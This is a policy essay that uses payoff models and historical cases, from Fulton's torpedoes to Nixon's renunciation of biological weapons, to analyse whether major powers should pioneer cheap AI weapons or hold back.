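Much of the disagreement over the 2015 letter was about *A*. The signatories believed that a military push by the major powers would make cheap weapons appear much sooner than they otherwise would, which suggests a high *A*. Simpson and Wallace thought that people would build them from civilian technology whatever armies did, which puts *A* close to zero. This difference alone could lead the two sides to give opposite advice, even if they agreed on every other number in the model.

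A race starts if even one power believes *A* is low. Suppose one government thinks *A* is 0.1 years and the other thinks it is 3 years. The first will pioneer whatever it expects its rival to do. The second would prefer that neither pioneered, but once it knows the first government's view, it will pioneer too, because its payoff is −55 if it does and −90 if it doesn't.

Nobody can observe *A* directly, because that would require knowing when the weapon would have spread if no one had pioneered it. It surely differs between weapons. FPV drones grew out of a hobby, so military development probably made them appear only slightly sooner. A swarm that stays coordinated under heavy jamming has few civilian uses, so without military research it might take many more years to appear. The letter's critics are probably right about weapons like FPV drones, while its signatories have a better case on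 weapons like jam-resistant swarms.

*A* also depends on what the pioneer does with its weapon. Iran surely spread the Shahed faster by supplying it to others than it would have by keeping it secret. A power that builds a few test models and guards them well might learn most of what it needs for defence while accelerating the spread only a little.

For AI in general, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much a leader's progress speeds up its follower. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan calculates from these two assumptions, not from measurements, that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from discoveries that leak out from the leader. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a leader who speeds up also speeds up the follower.

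Kempkey and colleagues argue that using military AI in wars between smaller powers also speeds its development and spread. If so, restraint by the United States and China would do little to delay low-end weapons as long as other armies keep improving them in combat.

### Which numbers matter most

The two thresholds follow from simple formulas:

both prefer to pioneer below *A* = (know-how − development cost) / yearly harm

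prisoner's dilemma up to *A* = (lead + know-how − development cost) / yearly harm

Changing the numbers moves the thresholds by very different amounts.

| Change to the model | Both prefer to pioneer below | Prisoner's dilemma up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 years | 1.75 years |
| Lead worth 60 | 0.25 years | 3.25 years |
| Know-how worth 0 | Never | 1.00 year |
| Development costs 20 | Never | 1.25 years |
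| Each year of acceleration costs 40 | 0.13 years | 0.88 years |
| Lead worth 7.5 | 0.25 years | 0.63 years |
| Lead worth 7.5, know-how worth 30 | 1.00 year | 1.38 years |
| Lead worth 7.5, know-how worth 30, each year costs 40 | 0.50 years | 0.69 years |

The case in which both prefer to pioneer is the most fragile. It depends on know-how being worth only 5 more than it costs to develop, so it disappears if that cost is 15 instead of 10. It also disappears if a government can learn to defend itself without pioneering, for example by copying a captured weapon, as the United States did with the Shahed.

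The last three rows show what happens when the weapon is cheap to copy. If rivals copy it four times as fast, a sole lead is worth about a quarter as much, and pioneering loses much of its appeal. But if the weapon also reaches more attackers, knowing how to stop it becomes perhaps twice as valuable, and pioneering regains some appeal. Those same attackers make each extra year of exposure more harmful, which lowers the thresholds again. By the last row, the prisoner's dilemma covers less than a fifth of a year, compared with a year and a half at the start.

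Rivalry between the two powers therefore matters less when the weapons are cheap enough to spread. Whether that spread strengthens or weakens the case for pioneering depends mostly on how the value of the know-how gained compares with the harm of earlier spread. The argument for staying ahead requires the know-how to be worth more than that harm, but a lead in the weapon does not always produce a good defence.

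The assurance game also depends on the assumption that a second pioneer adds nothing to the acceleration caused by the first. If each instead adds *A* years of its own, pioneering changes a power's payoff by 35 − 20*A* whatever its rival does. Each power then abstains if *A* is above 1.75 years, without needing to trust the other to do the same. A second pioneer probably adds some acceleration, but less than the first. Its programme reveals less, because everyone already knows that the weapon works, but it still gives spies and buyers another place to get it.

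### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance game, a power doesn't need to be certain of its rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival abstains. Pioneering instead of abstaining gains the power 35, but it causes 20*A* of harm that would not otherwise have happened if the rival was going to abstain. So the expected gain from pioneering is 35 − 20*A* × *p*, and abstaining is better when

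*p* > 1.75 / *A*

To abstain, a power must be 88% sure that its rival will too if *A* is 2 years, but only 35% sure if *A* is 5 years, because the shared harm is greater.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rely on this relationship to argue against a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. They conclude that even imperfect verification could support an agreement.

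Katzke and Futerman base their low payoffs for racing on assumptions that advocates of a race also make. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might attack to stop its completion. If the owner lost control of it, no army could stop it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions. This argument works well against someone who wants to race for total dominance, but less well for cheap AI weapons, which don't offer that. Katzke and Futerman also say that rivals can keep up when improvement is gradual, and suggest handling autonomous military drones in separate agreements.

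*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for shared harm, so there is little reason for restraint. Its justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while the danger from AI itself lies in the future. This is a fair point about how governments behave, and it applies to weapons too. If a government counts later harm at half its true size, the upper threshold in the small model doubles to 3.5 years.

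*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both considerations. Two states each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little. In between, they can face a trust game like the one above, or the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that a model of two identical powers cannot produce. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a stable pause possible in more cases. Quick copying should reduce that advantage, so the result fits the lower thresholds in the table.

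In all these models, each player chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the risk of a shared disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. The high-risk result is more hopeful than that of the assurance game, where mutual racing always remains possible. A company can slow down first because its rival also wants to avoid disaster and can respond. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built, because one can then gain a larger lead before the other reacts.

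The hopeful result may not apply to weapons. The danger from the companies' technology depends on how far it is ahead of safety research, so a pause gives that research time to catch up. But once others have copied a weapon design, a pause doesn't take it away from them.

A second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds doubt about whether the rival is rational or will race no matter what. If trust is low enough, both sides race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they could either stop at once or race to disaster. Better information can make matters worse, because a company that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for it to do so instead of stopping first.

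### When expected spread leads to war

A leader that expects to lose its advantage may use it while it lasts. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that bargain over something of value while a new weapon spreads. They assume acceleration rather than finding it. In their model, once one state has the weapon, the other becomes at least as likely to get it, because it now knows the weapon is possible and has someone to spy on.

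The state without the weapon cannot credibly promise to make no new demands once it has one, so its rival may prefer to attack first. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 now and 0.5 once both have the weapon. After a war, each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the disputed stake in every period, and both value the next period at 95% of the present one. Under Bas and Coe's formula, the leader attacks if the other side's chance of getting the weapon in the next period is above about 5%. If the weapon changed the leader's probability of winning by only 0.15, the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed the benefit, and the leader would not attack even if the weapon were certain to spread.

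Bas and Coe's clearest example is a cheap weapon, the musket. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast of New Zealand. These tribes attacked others that had none, in wars that lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the native population by more than a quarter through death and displacement. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked when they did because they knew that traders would soon supply everyone else. The timing fits this argument, though greed and old feuds could also explain some of the raids.

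Low-end drones probably do not meet the conditions for such a war between major powers. They have given neither Russia nor Ukraine a decisive edge, so gaining or losing a lead in them would not change the odds enough. The conditions could hold for a high-end AI system that located a rival's nuclear submarines. They could also hold between two militias if only one had drones. Bas and Coe warn that competition among major powers can unintentionally cause wars elsewhere.

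### Races that cut corners

A race can also affect how carefully each side works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

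If skill varies between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger here, while ignorance of the teams' skill lowers it. When everyone's skill is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, but one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, because a rival that close could overtake it by taking more risk.

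*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate that depends on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and over 99% of the time if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut more corners when they discover they are close.

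Neither model includes copying. If rivals could soon copy the winner, they would lose less by finishing behind, which is like lowering the enmity, so the race should become safer. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that danger rises with the loser's influence over the outcome. That is a problem for weapons that spread through leaks, because a careless follower can leak a design as easily as the leader can. Each side then has less reason to take precautions that the other may undo. A state that guards its designs poorly also increases *A* for everyone.

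*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lists uncontrolled proliferation among the shared risks of deploying a technology too early. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version in which a larger gap made the race safer when enmity was low and more dangerous when it was high. A long lead therefore does not reliably make a race safer, because a bitter enemy far behind may take the most risks. Similarly, in the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and they tended to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. A game among volunteers is weak evidence about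 governments, but it does not depend on the models' assumption of perfect rationality.

### Copying and close rivalry

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies. An inventor pays the full cost of research, but competitors can copy the result and take some of the benefit, so companies do less research than would be best for society. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that companies invest too little in AI, and that competition from other products is enough to take more than nine-tenths of a leading model's market share in its first year. Newer rivals account for most of that loss. The paper estimates that a small improvement benefits society 17% more than it benefits the company that makes it. This estimate holds rivals' strategies fixed, however, so it leaves out the effect of companies racing one another.

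The small model can include such spillovers. Suppose that a sole lead is worth only 5 and that a power that abstains can copy all of its rival's defensive know-how for free. If the rival pioneers, abstaining yields 10 − 20*A* and joining in yields 5 − 20*A*, so it is better to copy. Pioneering alone also yields 10 − 20*A*, so if *A* is above half a year, neither power will pioneer, whatever it expects the other to do. The software repairs that companies made with Claude Mythos were this kind of know-how. Knowing how to catch a jet drone is easier to keep secret, at least until the interceptor is in use.

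Copying also keeps rivals close together, and close rivals often spend more. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* that as competition among companies increases, innovation first rises and then falls. In their explanation, competition encourages evenly matched companies to innovate, because a small advance lets one pull ahead, but discourages companies that are far behind. A later review by Griffith and Van Reenen, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, traces how this idea shaped research in the field.

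The pattern seems to hold for weapons as well. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, finds that countries tend to put the most resources into a new weapon when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, and both try harder when the laggard catches up. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing is most tempting near parity. Fast copying therefore discourages spending by lowering the reward for each invention, but encourages it by repeatedly returning the two sides to parity, where they compete hardest. Russia and Ukraine fit the second effect better, since each has kept changing its drones even though the other copies or counters them within months. But they are at war, so falling behind would harm them far more than it would a company or a country at peace.

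A leader can try to escape this pattern by blocking the spread of its technology. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a leader deciding whether to let a laggard have technology that has civilian and military uses. In the model, the leader has a reason to block it when the gap is large, when countries cannot be sure of keeping what they produce, and when the laggard is poor at absorbing new technology. The last condition hardly holds for low-end drones, since a capable state can copy one within about a year.

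### More than two players

Restraint requires everyone who could pioneer to hold back, so it is harder to sustain with more players. Suppose *A* is 3.5 years, so a power abstains if it is at least 50% sure that no one else will pioneer. If it has one rival that is 90% likely to abstain, it abstains too. If it has nine rivals that act independently and are each just as likely to abstain, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so it pioneers.

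One player's restraint also achieves less when there are more players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that race through a dangerous period of development in 18 months. A rule on research that applied to all three would stretch this to 69 months, but restraint by one company would not slow the race, because the others would gain just as much from speed as before. Adding companies to the model makes each of them race harder.

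A third country can also reduce *A* for everyone else. If civilian technology would lead to a weapon in five years but another country will pioneer it in one, then restraint by the two major powers delays it by at most a year. In the small model, that shorter delay moves them from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma, so they could end up racing even if they trust each other completely.

An armed group that wants to attack cities will not bargain and does not see earlier spread as a harm, so no value of *A* would make it abstain. Such a group makes defensive know-how more valuable and each year of acceleration more harmful. But most such groups have copied weapons or received them from states, and a group that can only copy has to wait for someone else to pioneer. States could therefore delay its weapons, without its consent, by agreeing among themselves not to pioneer. If a group can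 instead build the weapon from civilian parts without waiting for any state, as Simpson expected, restraint gains the major powers almost nothing and leaves them less prepared.

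## When leading powers held back and when they pressed ahead

Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 both had to decide whether to develop weapons that might later help weaker rivals. If the argument for staying ahead describes how governments think, both countries should have been keenest to lead in the weapons they expected to become cheap and common, but the United States gave up the weapon that most clearly fit that description.

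### Fulton's torpedoes

Robert Fulton, an American inventor better known for his steamboats, built a submarine in France in 1800 and tried to interest Napoleon's navy in it. He later turned to Britain and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944), asked for £10,000 to come to England and £100,000 for the invention. He left Paris on 29 April 1804, after the British foreign secretary promised him generous treatment.

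Earl St Vincent, an admiral who had run the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty until May 1804, famously called the prime minister, William Pitt, "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging a kind of warfare that the leading sea power had no use for, and that would end its command of the sea if it worked. The first-hand account, in Fulton's *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810), places the conversation after a demonstration in October 1805, though History Today's *The Torpedo* dates the remark to 1804. Fulton had been explaining his "torpedo", which then meant an explosive charge that drifted or lay at anchor, much like a modern mine, but people often quote the remark as a comment on the submarine.

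Shortly before the demonstration, a naval captain had said that he would happily dine with a torpedo under his cabin. Two boats towed an 80-foot rope with a torpedo at each end, one of them loaded, towards an anchored 200-ton brig, the *Dorothea*. The tide swept the torpedoes under the hull, and after 18 minutes 180 pounds of gunpowder broke the ship in two.

Fulton wrote his pamphlet to persuade Congress to buy torpedoes, so he had an interest in reporting that a British admiral feared them. The reasoning still makes sense, because Britain had the most large warships and therefore the most to lose from a cheap way to sink them. Fulton invited his readers to compare the cost of torpedo boats with that of the frigate *Constitution*, which had cost $302,718 to build. He thought that a hundred anchored torpedoes could close the entrance to New York harbour.

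Pitt's government took the opposite view while it feared a French invasion. An expert commission advised against the submarine, but Pitt signed a contract with Fulton. The navy used Fulton's charges against the invasion fleet at Boulogne, with little effect. Six days after the *Dorothea* sank, the Royal Navy won the Battle of Trafalgar. Britain soon lost interest in Fulton's weapons once its command of the sea was secure.

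Britain lost little by dropping Fulton's weapons, because they were not ready. When Fulton repeated the demonstration in New York in 1807, both torpedoes misfired on the first attempt, the second attempt missed by about a hundred yards, and only the third destroyed the ship. Weaker navies later took up these ideas, as St Vincent had feared. The Confederacy sank Union warships with mines in the American Civil War, and German submarines came close to defeating Britain in 1917. But these successes came too long afterward to show whether British funding would have made the weapons effective much sooner.

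### Waiting, then outbuilding

Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship construction in the 1850s as Surveyor of the Navy, gave the Admiralty a more careful version of St Vincent's argument in 1858. He wrote that it was not in the interest of a country with so large a navy to introduce an important change that would require a new class of very costly ships. He argued that it should wait until foreign powers adopted such ships, when following them would become absolutely necessary.

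France had just begun the *Gloire*, a wooden warship covered in iron armour, which entered service in 1860. The French had paid to prove the idea, and a year later Britain followed with a larger and better ship, HMS *Warrior*, whose hull was made entirely of iron. *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* (Fuller, 2003) describes the *Warrior* and its sister ship as superior in almost every aspect of seakeeping, powerfully armed and well protected.

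Walker's approach had risks. In early 1861 the Admiralty's naval members learned that Napoleon III had ordered ten more armoured frigates, in addition to six already afloat or nearly finished. They feared that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. Meanwhile, the royal dockyards were full of unarmoured steamships that an earlier government had ordered to outnumber the French fleet. Walker's successor proposed armouring unfinished wooden battleships to save time and money.

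The ships were also expensive. Fuller puts the cost of the *Warrior* at more than £41 per ton, against an original estimate of £31.5. The *Achilles*, an improved version, cost about 25% more than its estimate. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, doubted that spending could secure lasting agreement on a British lead. He predicted that if Britain insisted on having twice as many armoured ships as France, the French emperor would laugh, tell the British to go ahead, and keep building.

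Britain did overtake France, because it had more shipyards and a much larger iron industry. Walker's advice depends on that kind of advantage, since a leader with no spare industrial capacity could not catch up after letting a rival go first.

### HMS *Dreadnought*

In October 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's senior officer. He believed in new weapons, and History Today quotes his complaint that the best of his colleagues failed to see the "vast impending revolution" that submarines would bring. Two years later he had done what Walker advised against, with HMS *Dreadnought*. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it the fastest battleship afloat.

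HMS Dreadnought made every older battleship look out of date, and Britain owned more of them than anyone else. Critics complained that Fisher had thrown away a lead that had taken decades to build. Germany had been far behind in the old type and could now start almost level in the new one. It commissioned its first dreadnought in October 1909, less than three years after Britain.

Fisher thought other navies would build this type of ship whatever he did. Congress had authorised two American battleships armed mainly with big guns in March 1905, seven months before work on the *Dreadnought* began, and Japan was planning something similar. The first of the American ships entered service in early 1910. If the Americans would have kept to that timetable without the *Dreadnought*, Fisher brought the new type forward by about three years. In terms of the payoff model, he believed the acceleration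 was small and a sole lead was worth having.

Historians disagree about how much Germany influenced the decision. Jon Sumida, who studied the navy's finances, put more weight on Fisher's need to save money by doing more with fewer ships.

The *Dreadnought* cost nearly £2 million and required one of the world's best shipyards to build, so Fisher did not have to worry that militias would acquire one. This makes the case weak evidence about cheap weapons, but it does suggest that a leading naval power will make its own fleet obsolete if it believes rivals are about to do so.

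### American armed drones

The United States armed its drones to kill Osama bin Laden. In the autumn of 2000, an unarmed Predator surveillance drone filmed a man in Afghanistan whom American officials took to be bin Laden, but no weapon could reach the spot quickly enough. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, pressed for an armed version. In February 2001, the Air Force fired a missile from a Predator in flight. Officials were still arguing over whether the CIA or the military should operate the armed drone when al-Qaeda attacked on 11 September. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October.

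Fear that others would get such weapons played no visible part in this decision, and for years hardly anyone else had them. The United States sold armed drones to very few allies, partly because of an international agreement that restricts exports of missiles and large drones. This restraint did not stop armed drones from spreading. China, which does not belong to the agreement, sold its own models widely, and by 2015 Nigeria and Iraq were using them against insurgents. Turkey wanted to buy American armed drones but met resistance in Congress, which probably helped push it to develop its own, the Bayraktar TB2. It has since exported the TB2 to dozens of countries.

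The United States' long lead in armed drones helped it hunt terrorists but did much less to prepare its forces for cheap drones used by others. When the Islamic State began dropping small bombs from commercial quadcopters in Iraq in 2016, the United States had fifteen years of experience with large armed drones but no ready defence against small ones. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, said the following year that the enemy had for a time held tactical superiority in the air just below American aircraft.

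This is a serious problem for the argument for staying ahead, which assumes that countries that master a weapon learn how to stop it. The Americans had mastered a different weapon, which cost millions of dollars and needed satellites and runways. They had little reason to work on counters because they had used it mostly against people who could not shoot back.

### Nixon and the cheap weapon of mass killing

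On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons of every kind. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records that he limited American work to defence, such as immunisation, and instructed the CIA to keep watching other countries' programmes. He still allowed offensive research where scientists needed it to work out what defences were required. The United States kept a stock of chemical weapons for retaliation, however, and promised only not to use them first.

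Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against biological weapons since 1963, when he visited the Army's germ warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick as a government consultant. At 94, he recalled the visit in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. A colonel showed him a building for producing anthrax spores and explained they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. To Meselson, their low cost was the best reason not to make them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked. The United States benefited from strategic weapons being expensive, because it could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not.

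Meselson's Senate testimony of April 1969 contains much of the same reasoning as the story told sixty years later, which may have become tidier with time. According to *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1970), he told the senators that germs had some advantages for poor and small countries without nuclear weapons, but none for nuclear powers. He said a major germ attack on the United States would be even more foolhardy than a nuclear one, because days would pass before people began to die, and the United States could fire all its missiles in the meantime. Senator Stuart Symington asked how it would know whom to fire at. Meselson admitted that he had no answer, but pointed out that the attacker could not count on staying anonymous.

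Other experts agreed that the United States would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament specialists. They judged that biological weapons added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent. They were also interested in a proposal to give up the weapons unilaterally while keeping the right to respond to a biological attack by any other means.

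It is harder to say how much Meselson's argument about cheapness moved Nixon. In an interview with John Rezek of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meselson said the memorandum prepared for the president gave two main reasons for giving up germ weapons. The United States had more reliable weapons for all its major military needs, and it could not effectively stop others from acquiring germ weapons while it was developing its own. The second reason is close to Meselson's own argument, since the worry was mainly about states that would otherwise have no means of mass killing.

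But Nixon also had political reasons. The Army had accidentally killed thousands of sheep with nerve gas in Utah in 1968, critics were attacking the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and he told his advisers that public relations were very important. Only the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to be able to retaliate in kind, argued for keeping the germ programme. A few months later Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Kissinger told Meselson that the only part of Meselson's paper on toxins that mattered to the president was a section on presidential authority and credibility.

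### The precedent applied to AI weapons

In August 2015 Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh replied to Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer who had called the open letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous" (Tegmark 2015, *Wallace defends AI weapons*). They argued that the leading power should want a ban out of self-interest, for the same reason Nixon wanted one on biological weapons. In their view, the United States is strong partly because effective weapons are expensive. If killing becomes cheap, states and groups that could never afford an air force gain more than the United States does, even if the United States invents the cheap weapon first.

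Russell developed the argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million such quadcopters. Because no person needs to supervise each one, a small group could launch them all at once. Russell considers them a weapon of mass destruction when used this way, and thinks the United States and Britain accepted the case against cheap weapons of mass destruction half a century ago.

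Russell had made a similar case to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the American and British delegations were not. He suspected that the Americans and British thought they had to keep their superiority over any enemy that might develop AI weapons.

The American and Cuban reactions are a little awkward for Russell's argument. If cheap AI weapons help the weak at the expense of the strong, the Americans should want a ban and the Cubans should oppose it. Perhaps the Americans had misjudged their interests, as Russell believes. Or perhaps both sides expected that, at least for some time, the strong would have far more of these weapons and use them better. The war in Ukraine fits the second explanation fairly well, since Russia has made cheap drones a contest of industrial production.

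Critics can also argue that the precedent is less encouraging than it looks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then, as Meselson acknowledges, expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992. Simpson would accept a ban only if it also bound a country's enemies, and this one did not restrain the most important of them for about twenty years.

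The Soviet violation shows that a leading power's example may not persuade its main rival. Whether Nixon was wrong to end the American programme depends on what the United States lost. Keeping the programme would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, and it probably would not have prevented the Soviet programme, since the two had already existed side by side for decades. American nuclear weapons still discouraged Moscow from using biological weapons. The greatest loss may have been to the effort against proliferation, because the Soviet programme trained many people whom other countries could later try to hire.

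Cheating on a ban on AI weapons would hurt the other side more than cheating on a ban on germ weapons. Meselson explained to Rezek that germs do not suit a fast-moving war, in which commanders want quick and predictable effects and soldiers can wear masks. A state that secretly kept a stock of anthrax therefore gained very little on the battlefield. Small drones have become so useful that Ukraine makes millions of them a year, and a state that secretly prepared autonomous ones could win battles with them.

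The nuclear deterrent also made it easier for Nixon to give up biological weapons, because he still had another means of mass killing. Nuclear weapons cannot replace small drones for tasks such as stopping an infantry attack or hitting a single truck. An army that gave up AI weapons would need another way to do these things, and guided shells and missiles cost far more.

Nixon's decision may also have been partly a bluff. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, suggested in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that American planners feared germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale, so by renouncing them Nixon was misleadingly signaling to other countries that germ weapons were hardly worth having. No president could send that message about drones, because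 anyone can watch videos of drone attacks in Ukraine.

### What separates the cases

Whether leading powers held back or pressed ahead depended mostly on four conditions: whether the weapon was useful to their own forces, whether it would spread without their help, whether they could catch up quickly if a rival went first, and whether defending against the weapon required working on it.

| Weapon | Useful to the leader? | Would spread anyway? | Could the leader catch up fast? | Does defence need offensive work? | What the leader did |
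|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedoes, 1804–05 | Only against an invasion fleet | Yes, but slowly | Yes | A little | Tried them, then lost interest |
| Armoured ships, 1858 | Very | Yes | Yes, in about a year | Yes | Waited, then outbuilt France |
| *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Very | Yes, within a few years | Probably | Yes | Pressed ahead |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly | Partly | Probably | Only small amounts | Gave them up |
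| Armed drones, 2001 | Very | Probably, but later | Probably | A little | Pressed ahead |

Whether a leading power holds back depends most on how useful the weapon is to it. No leader in the table gave up a weapon its forces badly wanted. The closest to an exception is the armoured ship, which Britain put off building only until France had built one.

The two battleship cases show that expecting a weapon to spread can encourage a leading power to build it first. British yards were fast in both periods, and the *Dreadnought* took only about 14 months to build, so Fisher could have let the Americans go first. He saw less point in waiting because foreign designs were already on the way, whereas Walker had hoped that nobody would force the change on Britain for some time. But Fisher was worried about other navies building one of the most expensive weapons in the world, not about the spread of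 a cheap one.

Biological weapons are the only case in which officials clearly worried that almost any state could afford the weapon, and their worry supported restraint. Meselson told Rezek that soon after the Second World War the American government had let its germ warfare scientists publish detailed papers on choosing, preparing and spreading the agents. By pressing ahead first, the United States therefore gave away much of the basic technology. Yet terrorists have hardly ever used it, so access to the technology does not always lead to widespread use.

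Five famous cases cannot establish a rule. Historians remember St Vincent because of his insult and Nixon because of the treaty that followed, but leading powers may have ignored many other weapons without anyone writing about it. None of the five weapons was at once very useful to major powers, cheap enough for small groups and certain to spread. Small drones are probably all three, so they are hard to judge by precedent.

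Today's AI weapons score differently at the two ends of the market.

| Condition | Low-end AI weapons | High-end AI weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to a major power? | Yes | Yes |
| Would spread anyway? | Yes, mostly from commercial parts | Slowly, and mainly to other major powers |
| Could a major power catch up fast? | In design, yes; in mass production, not always | Probably not |
| Does defence need offensive work? | Some, though captured weapons and a few copies may be enough | Probably more, since there may be nothing to capture before a war |

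By these measures, low-end weapons most resemble the armoured ships of 1858. A major power gains little by refusing to build them, because they will spread regardless, but it does not need to invent them either. The United States followed Walker's advice, perhaps without meaning to, when it copied Iran's Shahed in about a year. Britain, however, already had the shipyards and ironworks to outbuild France. Steckler's account of American dependence on Chinese motors and batteries suggests that the United States could copy a new drone quickly and still be unable to make enough of them.

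High-end weapons are closer to the *Dreadnought*, but a power that falls behind in them can't catch up as quickly as Britain could have. China took twelve years to follow the F-22 with its own stealth fighter. A power that waited for a rival to field a fleet of autonomous aircraft might remain behind for an entire war, so it has a strong reason to start early. But that reason comes from the rival's strength, and would exist even if no militia had drones.

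Nixon's precedent best fits a narrower class of weapons, the tiny people-hunting machines that Russell describes. They would be most useful for killing unprotected people in large numbers, which a major power either does not want to do or can already do with other weapons. An older agreement gave up only the small version of a weapon. In the 1860s a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body, and Russia, fearing an arms race, called a conference. The resulting St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding ordnance lighter than 400 grams but still allowed artillery shells. Russell notes that the limit still holds, at least approximately.

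## What the United States, China and Russia are doing

If major powers build AI weapons mainly to protect their people from cheap ones, their budgets and official explanations should show it. The American record is the easiest to check because so much of it is public. In November 2014 the Pentagon was more worried about rivals' growing strength than about cheap AI weapons, and it announced a "third offset strategy" to make up for that strength with better technology. The United States had used two earlier offsets to counter the Soviet Union's larger army, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s.

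Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, was the strategy's main advocate. In 2015, Roff quoted his fear of losing technical superiority. By then, Work had put AI and autonomy at the centre of the strategy, and he saw China and Russia as the United States' rivals.

### Replicator

By 2023 the Pentagon was also worried about how much China could build. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, thought it could outbuild the United States in almost anything. In August she announced a programme called Replicator. *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) describes its two aims as fielding thousands of affordable drones within two years and learning to buy such weapons faster. Hicks wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", according to *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). Another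 of her reasons, she told Robertson, was that the United States still needed to build up its own industry. Ukrainian soldiers were mostly buying drones from the Chinese company DJI.

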